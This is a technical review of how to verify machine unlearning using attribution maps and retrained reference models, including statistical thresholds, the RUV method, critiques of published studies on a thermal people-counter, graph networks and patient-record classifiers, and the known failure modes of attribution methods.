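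*AI Engram* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists retrained models in the same table as the unlearning methods and reports each method's gap to them. On a score called Tug-of-War, where higher is better, the retrained models reached 0.999 on CIFAR-10 and 0.985 on CIFAR-100. Another score, NMI, measures how much class structure remains in the network's activations, and lower is supposed to be better. On CIFAR-10, retraining gave an NMI of 0.410 and the unlearning method NegGrad gave 0.037. NegGrad would rank first by lowest value, but it was further from retraining than three of the other five existing methods in the comparison.

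For models that predict numerical properties of materials, *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning* (2026) uses the term "deletion floor" for the error that exact retraining leaves on the deleted target. The equivalent for the harbour counter is the retrained models' share of 0.11. An unlearned model with a share of zero would be further from that reference than one with a share of 0.12.

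### A threshold from five retrained models

Suppose the auditor retrains the harbour counter five times and gets shares of 0.09, 0.10, 0.11, 0.12 and 0.13. The mean is 0.11 and the standard deviation is

√[(0.02² + 0.01² + 0² + 0.01² + 0.02²) / 4] ≈ 0.016

An unlearned model with a share of 0.12 is 0.6 standard deviations above the mean, which is unremarkable. One with a share of 0.18 is 4.4 standard deviations above the mean and higher than every retrained model.

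To turn this into a threshold, the auditor can assume that retrained shares follow a normal distribution. The threshold has to allow for uncertainty about the mean as well as for variation between models:

0.11 + 2.13 × 0.0158 × √(1 + 1/5) ≈ 0.147

The factor 2.13 is the one-sided 5% critical value of the t distribution with four degrees of freedom, so a further retrained model would exceed 0.147 about one time in twenty. Assuming this distribution, a share of 0.18 has a p-value of about 0.008.

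Five values are too few to check whether the distribution is normal, and they give only a rough estimate of its spread. A 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation runs from 0.009 to 0.045. At the upper end, 0.18 would be only about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean.

A rank-based test avoids the assumption. If b of m retrained models have a share at least as high as the unlearned model's, the p-value is

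p = (b + 1) / (m + 1)

If the unlearned model's share is 0.12, two of the five retrained models have a share at least as high, so p = 3/6 = 0.5. If it is 0.18, none do, so p = 1/6 ≈ 0.17. With five retrained models, p can't be lower than 1/6, even if the unlearned model's share is 0.90. Reaching p = 0.05 requires at least 19 retrained models, or 39 for a two-sided test, which also checks for unlearning that went too far. With only five, it is better to report all the shares and the assumption behind the threshold than a p-value alone.

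If the retrained models' shares vary widely, the threshold can be so high that almost any model passes. The auditor should therefore also check that the original model fails the test. Here it clearly does, with a share of 0.40 against a threshold of 0.147. If its share had been 0.14, an operator who did nothing would have passed. In that case the auditor would need a more sensitive measure or more retrained models before testing the unlearned model.

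### Calibration in Representation Unlearning Verification

Control data can provide a threshold without any retraining. Zhou and colleagues developed this approach in Representation Unlearning Verification (RUV). RUV compares the activations of the original and unlearned models, so the auditor needs access to the networks' inner layers but not to their weights. It works in five steps:

1. Take the forget set and an equal number of retained records. If the request covers individual records, match the retained ones by class, so that deleted ships have retained ships as controls.
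2. For each record, measure four changes between the two models: which units respond most strongly, how far the record's representation moves, how many of its ten nearest neighbours it loses, and how much less closely it resembles reference records of its own class.
3. For each measure, subtract the average change in the retained records from the average change in the forget set. This gap removes any drift that affects all records equally.
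4. Shuffle the labels "forget" and "retained" 1,000 times and recalculate the four gaps after each shuffle. The shuffled gaps show what chance alone produces. Divide each real gap, minus its shuffled mean, by the standard deviation of the shuffled gaps.
5. Take the second largest of the four results. Accept the deletion if it exceeds about the 95th percentile of the second-largest results from the shuffles.

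Suppose representations move by an average of 0.30 in the forget set and 0.22 in the controls, a gap of 0.08. If the shuffled gaps have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.02, the standardised result is 4.0. Suppose the other three measures give 2.9, 1.2 and 0.3, and the threshold is 1.4. RUV accepts the deletion because the second-largest result, 2.9, is above the threshold. Using the second-largest result means at least two measures must pass the threshold, so a single outlier can't decide the outcome.

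Zhou and colleagues tested RUV on three image datasets with six ways of unlearning, including full retraining. It accepted 98.9% of deletions of a whole class or person and 94.9% of deletions of individual records. It also rejected over 99% of fake deletions in which the provider changed only the model's outputs. In a smaller comparison on CIFAR-10, they removed or replaced parts of the design:

| Version of RUV | Accuracy, class requests | Accuracy, sample requests |
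|---|---|---|
| Full design | 99.1% | 95.7% |
| No retained controls | 84.2% | 77.4% |
| One fixed threshold for every request | 90.6% | 84.8% |
| Largest of the four results | 94.5% | 90.1% |
| Smallest of the four results | 91.9% | 86.4% |

The controls made the largest difference. They also helped RUV reject models that had changed for other reasons. For example, when the operator deleted the wrong records, RUV correctly rejected 97.6% of class requests and 93.7% of sample requests.

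These accuracies don't measure how complete the deletions were. An unlearned model passes a test against retrained models if the auditor finds no remaining difference, but it passes RUV if the auditor finds a change concentrated on the forget set. Zhou and colleagues counted acceptance as correct whenever the provider had carried out an unlearning method, regardless of how much of the deleted data's influence remained. On CIFAR-10, RUV accepted 98.4% of deletions made with a method called SSD, although the model still classified 12.8% of the deleted class correctly, compared with 1.5% after retraining.

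Partial deletions show the same limit. When the provider removed only a quarter of the requested records before retraining, RUV accepted 6.8% of class requests and 3.7% of sample requests. When the provider removed three quarters, RUV accepted 84.2% of class requests and 64.7% of sample requests, although the remaining quarter still influenced the model.

Small requests are harder to verify. Accuracy for individual records fell to 80.6% when the request covered 1% of the training data, which is still 500 images. The shuffling also assumes that, without unlearning, the deleted and retained records would have changed in similar ways. Matching by class makes this plausible for individual records, but when a whole class is deleted, it has no retained members to serve as controls. If that class is unusually sensitive to any further training, the gap could reflect that sensitivity rather than unlearning.

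### Using the design for attributions

RUV measures representations, and its design hasn't been tested on attribution maps, so its accuracies of 98.9% and 94.9% can't be assumed to apply to them. As an example of the adapted calculation, suppose an operator deletes 500 photographs of ships, and the auditor picks 500 retained photographs of ships as controls. Between the original and unlearned models, the attribution share on the ship falls by an average of 0.05 in the deleted photographs and 0.04 in the controls. Most of the fall is general drift, and the gap of 0.01 is specific to the deleted photographs. If 200 of 1,000 shuffles give a gap at least that large, the p-value is 201/1,001 ≈ 0.20, so there is little evidence of a specific change.

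To apply the rule that two measures must agree, the auditor could use shares from two attribution methods, such as integrated gradients and occlusion, since two metrics calculated from one map would both contain that map's errors. The test could still miss many successful deletions of individual records, because retraining often leaves the maps for those records almost unchanged.

Photographs that no model trained on make a useful second control group. After a successful deletion, the maps for deleted ships should look more like those for unseen ships than those for retained ships, since a retrained model was not trained on deleted or unseen ships. If they still look more like the maps for retained ships, the deletion may be incomplete. This comparison is informative only if the original model's maps differ between ships it trained on and unseen ships.

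The harbour counter needs other controls because the operator deleted part of each label and kept every image. The auditor could compare the change in attribution on people with the change on vehicles. This comparison should use raw attribution totals, because shares add up to 1, so a drop in the share for people raises the share for everything else.

### When retraining is too expensive

Zhou and colleagues found that, on a small image network, one RUV check took 4.4 seconds and one retraining took about 1,170 seconds. At that rate, retraining the 19 models for a rank-based test would take a little over six hours. Retraining a large model even once may be infeasible.

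If the deleted data entered only during fine-tuning, the auditor can start from the model before that stage and repeat the fine-tuning without that data. Lanyon and colleagues needed about ten minutes to fine-tune a one-billion-parameter language model on TOFU, so using several seeds is practical at that size. These reference models share the audited model's pretraining, so they can't be used to check whether the deleted facts were also in the pretraining data.

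A single retrained model gives the auditor a reference for comparison but doesn't show how much attributions vary between training runs. If the operator still has several versions of the original model trained with different seeds, the auditor can use the variation among them as a rough estimate. This estimate may be too high or too low, because retraining without the deleted data can change how much the models vary. Using a smaller type of model that takes less compute to train is riskier still, since it may rely on different features altogether.

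For a planted marker, the auditor can use unfamiliar markers as controls. They could paste 19 other patches of the same size, with patterns the model has never seen, into the same pictures and measure the share of attribution on each. If the unlearned model puts more attribution on the white square than on any of the 19, the rank-based p-value is 1/20 = 0.05. The patches should be about as conspicuous as the square, or the difference in attribution may come from their appearance. This method requires no retraining, but all the comparisons come from one model, so they don't show how much the square's share would vary between training runs. It also works only for features that the retained data give the model no reason to use, so it wouldn't work for people in the harbour footage.

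## Three published checks on images, graphs and patient records

Three studies have used attribution scores, not just example pictures, to judge whether unlearning worked. Pujol Vidal and colleagues tested the harbour counter, *Forget and Explain* tested graph neural networks, and a master's thesis from Montréal tested a classifier of patient records. Each study concludes that attributions reveal more about unlearning than accuracy or membership inference does alone. The published numbers do not fully support that conclusion, and some of them reflect how the experimenters edited the data or printed the results rather than what the model had forgotten.

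### The harbour counter

Pujol Vidal and colleagues used just over a million thermal frames, filmed on 188 days above the harbourfront in Aalborg, Denmark. They trained the original counter and the retrained one for ten epochs, or passes through the data, each from random weights. The four unlearned models started as copies of the original and trained for three more epochs on the labels without people. The methods differ in what they do to the copy first:

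- Fine-tuning leaves it as it is.
- Pruning sets the smallest 95% of its weights to zero.
- Reinitialising gives those weights new random values.
- The noise method, which they call Confuse, adds random noise to the weights of the convolutional layers.

The last three come from high-ranking entries in a 2023 unlearning competition. Those entries were designed for classifiers, so Pujol Vidal and colleagues dropped the parts that need class probabilities. They expected that fine-tuning alone would not be enough, because new labels change the task but may leave the network's internal features of people in place.

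They then made SIDU heatmaps and measured coverage, the average share of a map that falls inside the boxes around people or around the retained objects. The last two columns below are calculated from their results.

| Model | Counting error | Coverage of people (×10⁻³) | Coverage of retained objects (×10⁻³) | Gap closed for people | People ÷ retained objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.04 | 3.977 | 3.903 | 0% | 1.02 |
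| Retrained | 0.55 | 1.223 | 3.299 | 100% | 0.37 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.61 | 2.802 | 6.827 | 43% | 0.41 |
| Pruned | 0.61 | 2.511 | 6.434 | 53% | 0.39 |
| Reinitialised | 0.57 | 2.214 | 5.464 | 64% | 0.41 |
| Noise added | 0.59 | 1.989 | 7.632 | 72% | 0.26 |

Pujol Vidal and colleagues note that the four unlearned models have nearly the same counting error, so error alone gives little reason to prefer one method. Coverage of people differs more, and is highest after fine-tuning and lower after the three purpose-built methods. The researchers take this as evidence that the purpose-built methods work. But coverage in all four models is still higher than in the retrained model, so they conclude that traces of people remain.

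The paper treats the unlearned models' high coverage of retained objects as a further success and suggests that unlearning can focus a model better than retraining does. But the noise method's coverage is 7.632, more than twice the retrained model's 3.299. A model unlearned this way may count well, but it distributes its attribution differently from a model that never learned to count people.

This difference also affects the ranking. An unlearned model that puts more of its map on every kind of object also covers more of the people, especially where a rider's box overlaps a bicycle's. Dividing the coverage of people by the coverage of retained objects removes that shared increase. Fine-tuning, the worst method by coverage, then closes 94% of the gap to retraining, and pruning comes closest at 97%. The noise method, the best by coverage, overshoots retraining, at 117% of the gap.

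Coverage measures how much of the whole map lies on people, while the ratio measures how the map divides between people and other objects. The ratio also falls when coverage of bicycles rises and coverage of people stays the same, so it isn't automatically the better measure. Because the two measures rank the methods differently, the results don't establish which method removed the most dependence on people.

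#### How much coverage would chance produce?

Over 99% of every map lies on water, quay and other background. People and retained objects together make up 0.45% of the retrained model's map and 0.96% of the fine-tuned model's.

Small objects naturally get small shares, so the useful comparison is with a completely even map, whose coverage equals the fraction of the frame that the boxes occupy. Pujol Vidal and colleagues don't report that fraction, but the dataset's statistics allow a rough estimate. ChaLearn's *Long-Term Thermal Imaging (LTD, ECCV'22)*, the page of a competition that used the same footage, lists 5.84 million boxes around people in 1.07 million frames, or about 5.5 per frame. Johansen, Jacques Junior and colleagues (2023), in *ChaLearn LAP Seasons in Drift Challenge*, ran their baseline detector on images of 384 × 288 pixels. At that size, the original counter's coverage of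 people corresponds to

0.003977 × 384 × 288 ≈ 440 pixels per frame, or 440/5.5 ≈ 80 pixels per person.

An even map would therefore match the original model's coverage if the average box around a person measured about 9 × 9 pixels, an area of about 80 pixels. With larger boxes, the even map would score higher than the original model, even though that model's task was to count people. ChaLearn classes 97% of these boxes as small, meaning under 1,024 pixels, so an average area above 80 pixels is quite possible.

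The remaining boxes make the problem look worse. The size table in Johansen and colleagues lists 176,881 large boxes around people, each covering more than 9,216 pixels. If that count is correct and the boxes don't overlap, they alone would give an even map a coverage of about 14 × 10⁻³, over three times the original model's. But the count may be an error, because the table lists only 454 medium boxes and 5.66 million small ones, a strange distribution for people walking towards and away from a camera.

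Area can't explain the differences between models, because each was presumably tested on the same frames and boxes. The threefold drop from the original model to the retrained one is therefore a real difference between their maps. But it is unclear whether the original model's map was concentrated on people. If it wasn't, SIDU was poorly suited to this counter, and a low score after unlearning would mean little.

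SIDU, which favours masks that preserve the model's output, may also behave differently for the two models because their outputs have different ranges. In a frame with six pedestrians and nothing else, the original model counts about six, and hiding some of them changes the count noticeably. The retrained model counts about zero whatever the mask hides, so the masks get similar weights and the map mostly reflects tiny fluctuations. Coverage divides each map by its own total, so this nearly arbitrary map has as much weight in the average as any other. People account for 85% of the boxes in the dataset, so frames like this could be common. Separate averages for frames with and without retained objects would show how much these frames affect the result.

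#### One run per model

The table reports one training run for each model. If the standard deviation between retrained counters with different seeds were 0.5 × 10⁻³, the fine-tuned model would be 3.2 standard deviations above the retrained one, and the noise model would be 1.5 above it. If the standard deviation were 1 × 10⁻³, the fine-tuned model would be only 1.6 above it. The study doesn't include the data needed to tell which case applies.

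Random starting weights also complicate Attention Shift, which measures how much a map changed. The retrained model's maps differed from the original's by 2.09 × 10⁻⁵, and the unlearned models' by 1.39 to 1.49 × 10⁻⁵. The unlearned models may have shifted less because they started from the original's weights, while the retrained model started from new random ones, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that they still attend to people. A second counting model trained on the original labels with a new seed might have shifted as far as the retrained model while still counting every person.

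Their example heatmaps are inconclusive. In the scene they print, they say the maps of both the original and the retrained model show significant attention to regions with people, while the unlearned models' maps show less. Judged by that scene, the retrained model would be worse than the unlearned models it is supposed to validate, although its average coverage of people is the lowest of all.

The experiment also tests a narrower request than its privacy setting suggests. Only the labels changed, so retraining still used the images of pedestrians. The counter learned to leave pedestrians out, which may require it to recognise them. Lower coverage can suggest that the count depends less on people, but it can't show that images of a particular passer-by have lost their influence, because no model in the study was trained without those images.

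Measured by coverage, all four methods moved the counter's maps away from the original model's and towards the retrained model's, and fine-tuning moved them least. It is unknown whether any of the remaining gaps is larger than the difference between two retrained counters.

### Deleted nodes in five graphs

*Forget and Explain* has a broader design, with three networks of papers linked by citations (Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed) and two networks of researchers linked by joint papers (Coauthor-CS and Coauthor-Physics). On each of the five, it trains a graph convolutional network (GCN), which combines neighbours' features with fixed weights, and a graph attention network (GAT), which learns the weights. Both predict a node's category. It then deletes a random 5% of the nodes and compares retraining with three faster methods, GNNDelete, GraphEditor and IDEA, the last of which offers certified unlearning.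 It runs every combination with three random seeds.

These are the average results for the GCN on Cora. The membership column gives the area under the curve (AUC) for an attack that guesses which nodes were in the training set. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1.

| Method | Share on deleted nodes, before → after | Heatmap Shift | Links changed near deleted nodes | Membership AUC, before → after |
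|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 4.77% → 0% | 0.016 | 6,975 | 0.520 → 0.525 |
| GNNDelete | 4.74% → 0% | 0.015 | 6,975 | 0.520 → 0.515 |
| GraphEditor | 4.70% → 5.32% | 0.006 | 1,113 | 0.520 → 0.521 |
| IDEA | 5.00% → 4.77% | 0.005 | 0 | 0.519 → 0.519 |

*Forget and Explain* counts unlearning as effective if the deleted nodes no longer carry attribution and the surrounding map and links have changed substantially. By this standard, forgetting is nearly complete with retraining and GNNDelete and partial with GraphEditor, while IDEA leaves residual signals. The results are similar on the other four graphs and with the GAT. The paper acknowledges that the deleted nodes' share of attribution must be zero when a method removes those nodes, so it also uses the changes in the surrounding map and links as evidence.

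#### The model or the edited graph?

If the deleted nodes stay in the graph, as they did with IDEA, any model will give them some attribution, because the method measures how strongly the error responds to each node's features. Even a perfectly retrained model, run on the unedited graph, might put close to 5% of its attribution on them, which is the proportion of nodes that were deleted. IDEA's final attribution shares for the deleted nodes, between 4.6% and 5.1% in all ten combinations, are therefore compatible with both complete forgetting and no forgetting.

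The same applies to GraphEditor. Its shares are non-zero, so the target nodes were still in the graph too. Its final shares range from 3.8% to 5.3%, but we can't judge them without a retrained model's share on the same graph for comparison.

The count of changed links does not depend on the model. It is identical for retraining and GNNDelete in every combination, although the two methods change the weights differently, and it is exactly zero for IDEA, which did not edit the graph. An operator could get the same score as retraining by removing the nodes from the graph and leaving the original model's weights unchanged.

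Cora's size suggests how the three levels arise. The graph has 10,556 links, counting each in both directions. A link remains only if both nodes it connects remain, so deleting 5% of the nodes should remove about 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of the links, or 1,029. GraphEditor's figure of 1,113 is close. For Coauthor-CS, which has 163,788 links, the estimate is 15,969 and GraphEditor's figure is 15,632. The fit is poorer on Pubmed and Coauthor-Physics.

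Retraining deletes the same nodes, so it can't really remove 6,975 links, two thirds of the graph. The metric probably compares the neighbourhoods within two steps of each deleted node. Once those nodes are gone, the program can't draw the neighbourhoods around them, so it counts all the links in them as changed, including links between retained nodes. The difference between "partial" and "near-complete" forgetting would then depend on whether the deleted nodes remained in the graph as isolated points.

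Heatmap Shift does involve the model, but most of it comes from nodes that nobody asked to delete. After retraining on Cora, the deleted nodes each lose an average of 0.014, which is all the attribution they had. The average change over all nodes is 0.016, so the retained nodes must have changed by

(0.016 − 0.05 × 0.014) / 0.95 ≈ 0.016

on average. Before the deletion, an average node held only about 0.015. The retained nodes' attributions thus changed by as much as those nodes had to begin with. New random weights, new links and a different overall gradient size could all contribute, and the metric doesn't separate them from forgetting.

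IDEA is the only case where the graph stayed the same, so any shift must come from the model. Its update barely changed the maps, with shifts between 0.001 and 0.012. That might be a failure, but it might also be correct, because a retrained model might differ little from the original. The paper uses the standard data splits, and Cora's gives training labels to only 140 of the 2,708 nodes. A random 5% of all nodes would include about seven of those labeled nodes. The other deleted nodes contributed features and links to training but no labels.

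#### Inconsistent baselines and missing measurements

The "before" shares in each combination should match across methods, since the paper holds the forget set fixed for each seed and unlearning hasn't started. But for the GCN on Pubmed, they range from 4.23% to 4.99%, a spread of 0.76 points, which is about as large as the 0.80-point rise reported for GraphEditor there. The counts of changed links should also match between the GCN and the GAT because they depend only on the graph and the forget set, but on Cora they are 6,975 and 7,151. The deleted nodes or the original models evidently weren't the same throughout.

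The membership results can't resolve the question either. Across all graphs, models and methods, the AUC lies between 0.501 and 0.561 both before and after deletion. The attack barely worked on the original models, so deletion could hardly weaken it. Retraining, which certainly removes the nodes, raised the AUC in seven of the ten combinations. The largest drop, from 0.559 to 0.526, came from GNNDelete on Citeseer, where retraining gave 0.553. *Forget and Explain* treats a lower AUC as better, but this drop moved GNNDelete further from the retrained model's AUC. The attack also covers the whole graph, so it doesn't test whether someone could still recognise the deleted nodes. The paper presents it only as a supplementary check.

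The tables contain no classification accuracy, so it is unclear whether the unlearned models still worked. The Graph Rule Shift results suggest that some may not have. This metric counts the rules lost by a decision tree that imitates the model. A tree with three levels of questions has at most eight rules, and GraphEditor's trees lost all eight in seven of the ten combinations. This would happen if the model gave every node the same answer, but a fault in fitting the tree could also cause it, and either possibility needed investigation.

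Other research supports some scepticism about graph unlearning. *A Cognac Shot to Forget Bad Memories* (2025) studies graphs that contain manipulated data and finds that existing methods fail to remove the effects of the manipulation, even when the operator knows every manipulated item. It targets a specific harmful effect on predictions, which can persist after the responsible nodes have been removed from the graph, so an attribution share of zero on those nodes would not show that the effect is gone.

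### LIME on breast-cancer records

Kasrelou (2025), in *Verifiability of Unlearning Schemes Through Local Explanation*, used records of 4,016 breast-cancer patients to train a small neural network with one hidden layer of 100 units. The network uses 15 inputs, such as age, tumour stage and months of survival after diagnosis, to predict whether a patient was alive or dead. The forget set was the first 1,200 training records, about 37% of the training set. Kasrelou first tried smaller numbers and chose 1,200 after the model's accuracy recovered to an acceptable level.

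The thesis compares six interventions. Three of them change the data:

- Excluding the records from training, within a scheme modelled on SISA.
- Adding slight noise to the records, with a factor of 0.01, and training on them anyway.
- Reversing the digits and letters in the records, so that 123 becomes 321, and training on the result.

The other three change the network's weights:

- Setting weights below 0.01 in size to zero.
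- Replacing weights with values computed in advance from the 1,200 records.
- Adding 0.01 to the weights and biases of the first layer.

In a thesis, Kasrelou reasons that if a network has forgotten a record, LIME's attributions around that record should redistribute among the features. Kasrelou finds this redistribution and presents it as local evidence of successful unlearning. Based on the attributions, accuracy and a membership test, Kasrelou rates excluding the records and adding noise as the best methods, and shifting the weights as the weakest for privacy.

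These are the attributions for five of the 15 features. The last row, calculated from the thesis's full table, is the sum of the absolute changes from the original model over all 15.

| Feature | Original | Records excluded | Noise added | Digits reversed | Small weights cut | Weights replaced | Weights shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival months | −0.1353 | −0.1353 | −0.1373 | 0.0918 | −0.1174 | −0.1356 | −0.1434 |
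| Oestrogen status | −0.0962 | −0.0962 | −0.0675 | 0.0004 | −0.0702 | −0.0627 | −0.0603 |
| Overall stage | −0.0533 | −0.0533 | 0.0080 | −0.0260 | −0.0047 | 0.0026 | 0.0071 |
| Progesterone status | −0.0361 | −0.0361 | −0.0284 | 0.0271 | −0.0570 | −0.0463 | −0.0380 |
| Positive lymph nodes | 0.0293 | 0.0293 | 0.0406 | −0.0379 | 0.0094 | 0.0478 | 0.0433 |
| Total change | – | 0 | 0.27 | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.29 |

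#### Two identical columns

The network that never trained on the 1,200 records has the same attributions as the original, to every printed digit, for all 15 features. Yet excluding the records changed accuracy from 87% to 89% and precision from 60% to 70%. LIME also samples at random, so even two runs on one model usually differ in the later digits. The two columns almost certainly show one set of results printed twice. The thesis's discussion also describes a significant rise in the attributions of two tumour-stage features after the records were excluded, but the table shows no change.

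The column labelled "original" may belong to the network trained without the records, or LIME may have explained a different patient for those two columns. Replacing weights left accuracy, precision, recall and the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) exactly as they were in the original model. A network that barely changed should have nearly the same attributions as the original, but the total difference here is 0.27. The network with replaced weights differs by only 0.08 from the one with added noise and 0.09 from the one with shifted weights, so the "original" column is the outlier in this group.

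The table has no usable evidence about excluding the records, the only intervention that certainly kept them out of training. If the original model's column is wrong, every total in the last row measures change from the wrong starting point. If that column is right, the results for excluding the records are missing.

#### Reversed digits and reversed signs

Reversing the digits produced by far the largest shift. Eleven of the 15 attributions changed sign, including those for survival months and oestrogen status. This would count as the most successful unlearning in the thesis under the rule that redistribution indicates forgetting.

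A simpler explanation is that LIME explained the opposite outcome. The evidence comes from the performance figures. If a fraction q of the test patients belongs to the class that the scores treat as positive, the network's mistakes consist of the positives it misses and its false alarms:

1 − accuracy = q × [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision)/precision]

The original network had an accuracy of 0.87, a precision of 0.60 and a recall of 0.49, which gives q = 0.13/0.837 ≈ 16%. For the network trained on reversed digits, the corresponding values were 0.89, 0.90 and 0.97, which gives q = 0.11/0.138 ≈ 80%. Both networks were tested on the same patients, so the positive class must have switched from the minority who died to the majority who survived. The average predicted probability rose similarly, from between 0.15 and 0.20 for the other five interventions to about 0.82 for the reversed digits.

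In a classifier with two outcomes, the probability of survival is one minus the probability of death. LIME's linear models for the two outcomes therefore have the same coefficients with opposite signs. If an auditor explained death before the deletion and survival after it, every sign would flip even if the network had not changed. Reversing the signs in that column to undo the switch reduces the total change from 0.70 to 0.37, close to the 0.33 from cutting small weights.

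The intervention itself may have caused the switch. Reversing the letters turns "Alive" and "Dead" into "evilA" and "daeD", which also reverses their alphabetical order. Standard label encoders number categories alphabetically, so if the outcome labels were also reversed before encoding, survival rather than death would have become class 1.

#### Shifts without forgetting

The thesis's criterion would be unreliable even if the table were correct. Adding 0.01 to the weights produced a slightly larger total change than adding noise to the records (0.29 against 0.27), yet Kasrelou rates the first method among the weakest and the second among the best. Cutting and shifting weights also had no connection to the 1,200 patients. None of the 1,500 weights (15 × 100) in the network's first layer belongs to a particular patient, so any other deletion request would have led to the same edits. Replacing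 weights with values computed from the 1,200 records would, if anything, increase those records' influence.

A correct deletion might hardly change the attributions. If the 1,200 patients were typical of the rest, a network retrained on the remaining 2,000 or so would learn much the same relationship between tumour stage and death. The new random starting weights would still redistribute the attributions somewhat, as Madhyastha and Jain found for text classifiers, so a shift can appear even when the network has forgotten nothing.

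The membership test in the thesis doesn't fill the gap. It compares the average predicted probability of death for training patients with that for test patients, for instance 0.149 and 0.160 after the records were excluded. Kasrelou interprets such small differences as resistance to attack. But a reasonable classifier's average should be near the actual death rate, about 16% by the calculation above. A classifier could be very sure about each patient it had memorised and still produce that average. The test also treats the whole training set as members, so it doesn't test the 1,200 records separately.

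### The controls each study needed

The easiest control for the harbour counter requires no training. An auditor could move each person's box to a random position in the same frame and recalculate coverage. The average over many such moves is the score expected from a map unrelated to where people are, and it requires no assumption about box sizes. If the original model's score did not clearly exceed that average, the auditor would need another attribution method before judging any unlearned model.

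The study also needed several counters trained from scratch on the reduced labels, and several trained on the original labels with new seeds. The first group would show whether the noise method's coverage of 1.989 × 10⁻³ is unusual for a model that never learned to count people. The second would show how far Attention Shift rises when only the seed changes. Training five counters in each group would take 100 epochs in total, five times as many as the original and retrained models took together.

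The graph study mainly needed to run its existing models differently. Running the original, retrained and unlearned models on the full graph would give the retrained model's share on the deleted nodes, which is the missing reference for IDEA's 5%. Running all three on the reduced graph would remove the effect of the edited links. Comparing the deleted nodes with an equally large random set of retained nodes would show whether any shift is specific to the deletion. The membership attack should compare deleted nodes that had training labels with nodes that never did, so the forget set would need enough nodes that had training labels. Manipulated nodes like those in *A Cognac Shot to Forget Bad Memories* would provide a forget set with a known effect on the original model's predictions.

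The network for the patient records is small enough that an auditor could easily retrain it without the 1,200 records 19 times, the minimum for a rank-based test at the 5% level. Kasrelou planned a comparison with a network retrained from scratch, but the table of attributions in the thesis has no separate column for one. Kasrelou also doesn't identify the patient whose prediction LIME explained or say whether that patient was among the 1,200. A proper comparison would cover many deleted patients and a matched group of retained ones, and use the same random samples to explain each model's predicted probability of death. Repeating LIME on the original model with new samples would show how much the attributions shift from sampling alone.

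## When attribution maps give the wrong answer about dependence

An attribution check can miss a dependence that the model still has, so that a failed deletion passes the check. It can also report a dependence that the model lacks, which makes a successful deletion look like a failure. Experimenters measure how often each error occurs by training models on a planted feature and checking whether attribution methods find it.

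### Backup evidence and saturation

Suppose a counter recognises a bicycle by its wheels or its rider, whichever gives the stronger signal. If a is the signal from the wheels and b the signal from the rider, the score is f = max(a, b). In one frame a = 1 and b = 0.9, so the score is 1. If a bollard hides the wheels, the score falls only to 0.9, because the counter falls back on the rider. Most attribution methods give the rider nothing:

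| Method | Wheels | Rider |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 | 0 |
| Occlusion | 0.1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley values, baseline (0, 0) | 0.55 | 0.45 |

The maximum stays at 1 if b changes slightly or the rider is completely covered. Integrated gradients also fails, because a stays larger than b along the whole path from the baseline. Shapley values do give the rider credit. Adding the rider first raises the maximum by 0.9 and adding it second raises it by nothing, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.45.

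The auditor can avoid this miss by also mapping frames where the wheels are hidden. With a = 0, all four methods give the rider full credit. Tests that grade a map by deleting its top features have the same weakness, as Zhou, Booth and colleagues note in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021). If either of two features is enough for the prediction, whichever one the test removes first appears not to matter.

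Saturation can even reverse the result. Let x be the visible fraction of a person, and let the original model compute min(2x, 1). At x = 1 the output has levelled off, so the gradient is zero. Suppose partial unlearning changes the model to 0.8x. Covering the person now lowers the output by 0.8 instead of 1, so the model depends on the person less than before. But the gradient rises from 0 to 0.8, so an auditor who compared gradient maps would conclude that unlearning had created the dependence.

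### Experiments with a planted dependence

An experimenter can be sure that a model depends on a feature only if nothing else in the data predicts the label. Zhou, Booth and colleagues set up this condition with photographs of easily confused bird species. They assigned the labels at random, then altered every image with a positive label by adding a watermark, blur or noise, or by changing the brightness or hue. The alteration was then the only thing that predicted the label, so a model with high accuracy had to be using it. Of 100 networks, 70 reached over 95% accuracy, so nearly all the attribution in those networks' maps should have fallen on the altered region.

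None of the five methods tested (plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) did this consistently. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of its attribution in the region when the region covered 40% of the image. An even map would have placed 40% there, so SHAP's ratio to area was only 1.7, out of a possible 2.5. The methods also detected the presence of a watermark more easily than its absence, even though the networks could use its absence equally well as evidence for the other label.

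Unlearning often leaves a partial dependence, so an auditor also needs the altered region's share of attribution to fall as dependence falls. Zhou, Booth and colleagues tested this by tracking the maps during training, as the model's accuracy rose and it therefore relied more on the alteration. SHAP's share rose steadily for watermarks, but the other combinations of method and alteration showed weak or noisy trends. In a second test, they kept each original label with probability r, which made the birds partly informative. For a near-perfect classifier, the Shapley axioms require the altered region's share to be at least 1.5 − r, or 80% at r = 0.7. SHAP's share for watermarks again moved in the right direction as r changed, but for the other alterations even SHAP did not follow the expected pattern.

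They also tested attention weights, which people sometimes read as attributions for text. In beer reviews, they changed every article to "the" for one label and to "a" for the other, so only the articles predicted the label. The classifier was over 97% accurate, but the articles received 8.6% of the attention, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, measured false alarms as well as misses. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and planted a signal in the images of one class: a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To check whether a network depended on the signal, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes and counted how often the prediction switched to the class with the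 planted signal. They classified a network as relying on the signal if its predictions switched more than 85% of the time, and as normal if they switched less than 10% of the time.

The table shows how closely, by SSIM, the maps of tagged images matched an ideal map with all its attribution on the tag. In each cell, the first number is for a network that relied on the tag and the second is for a normal network.

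| Method | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

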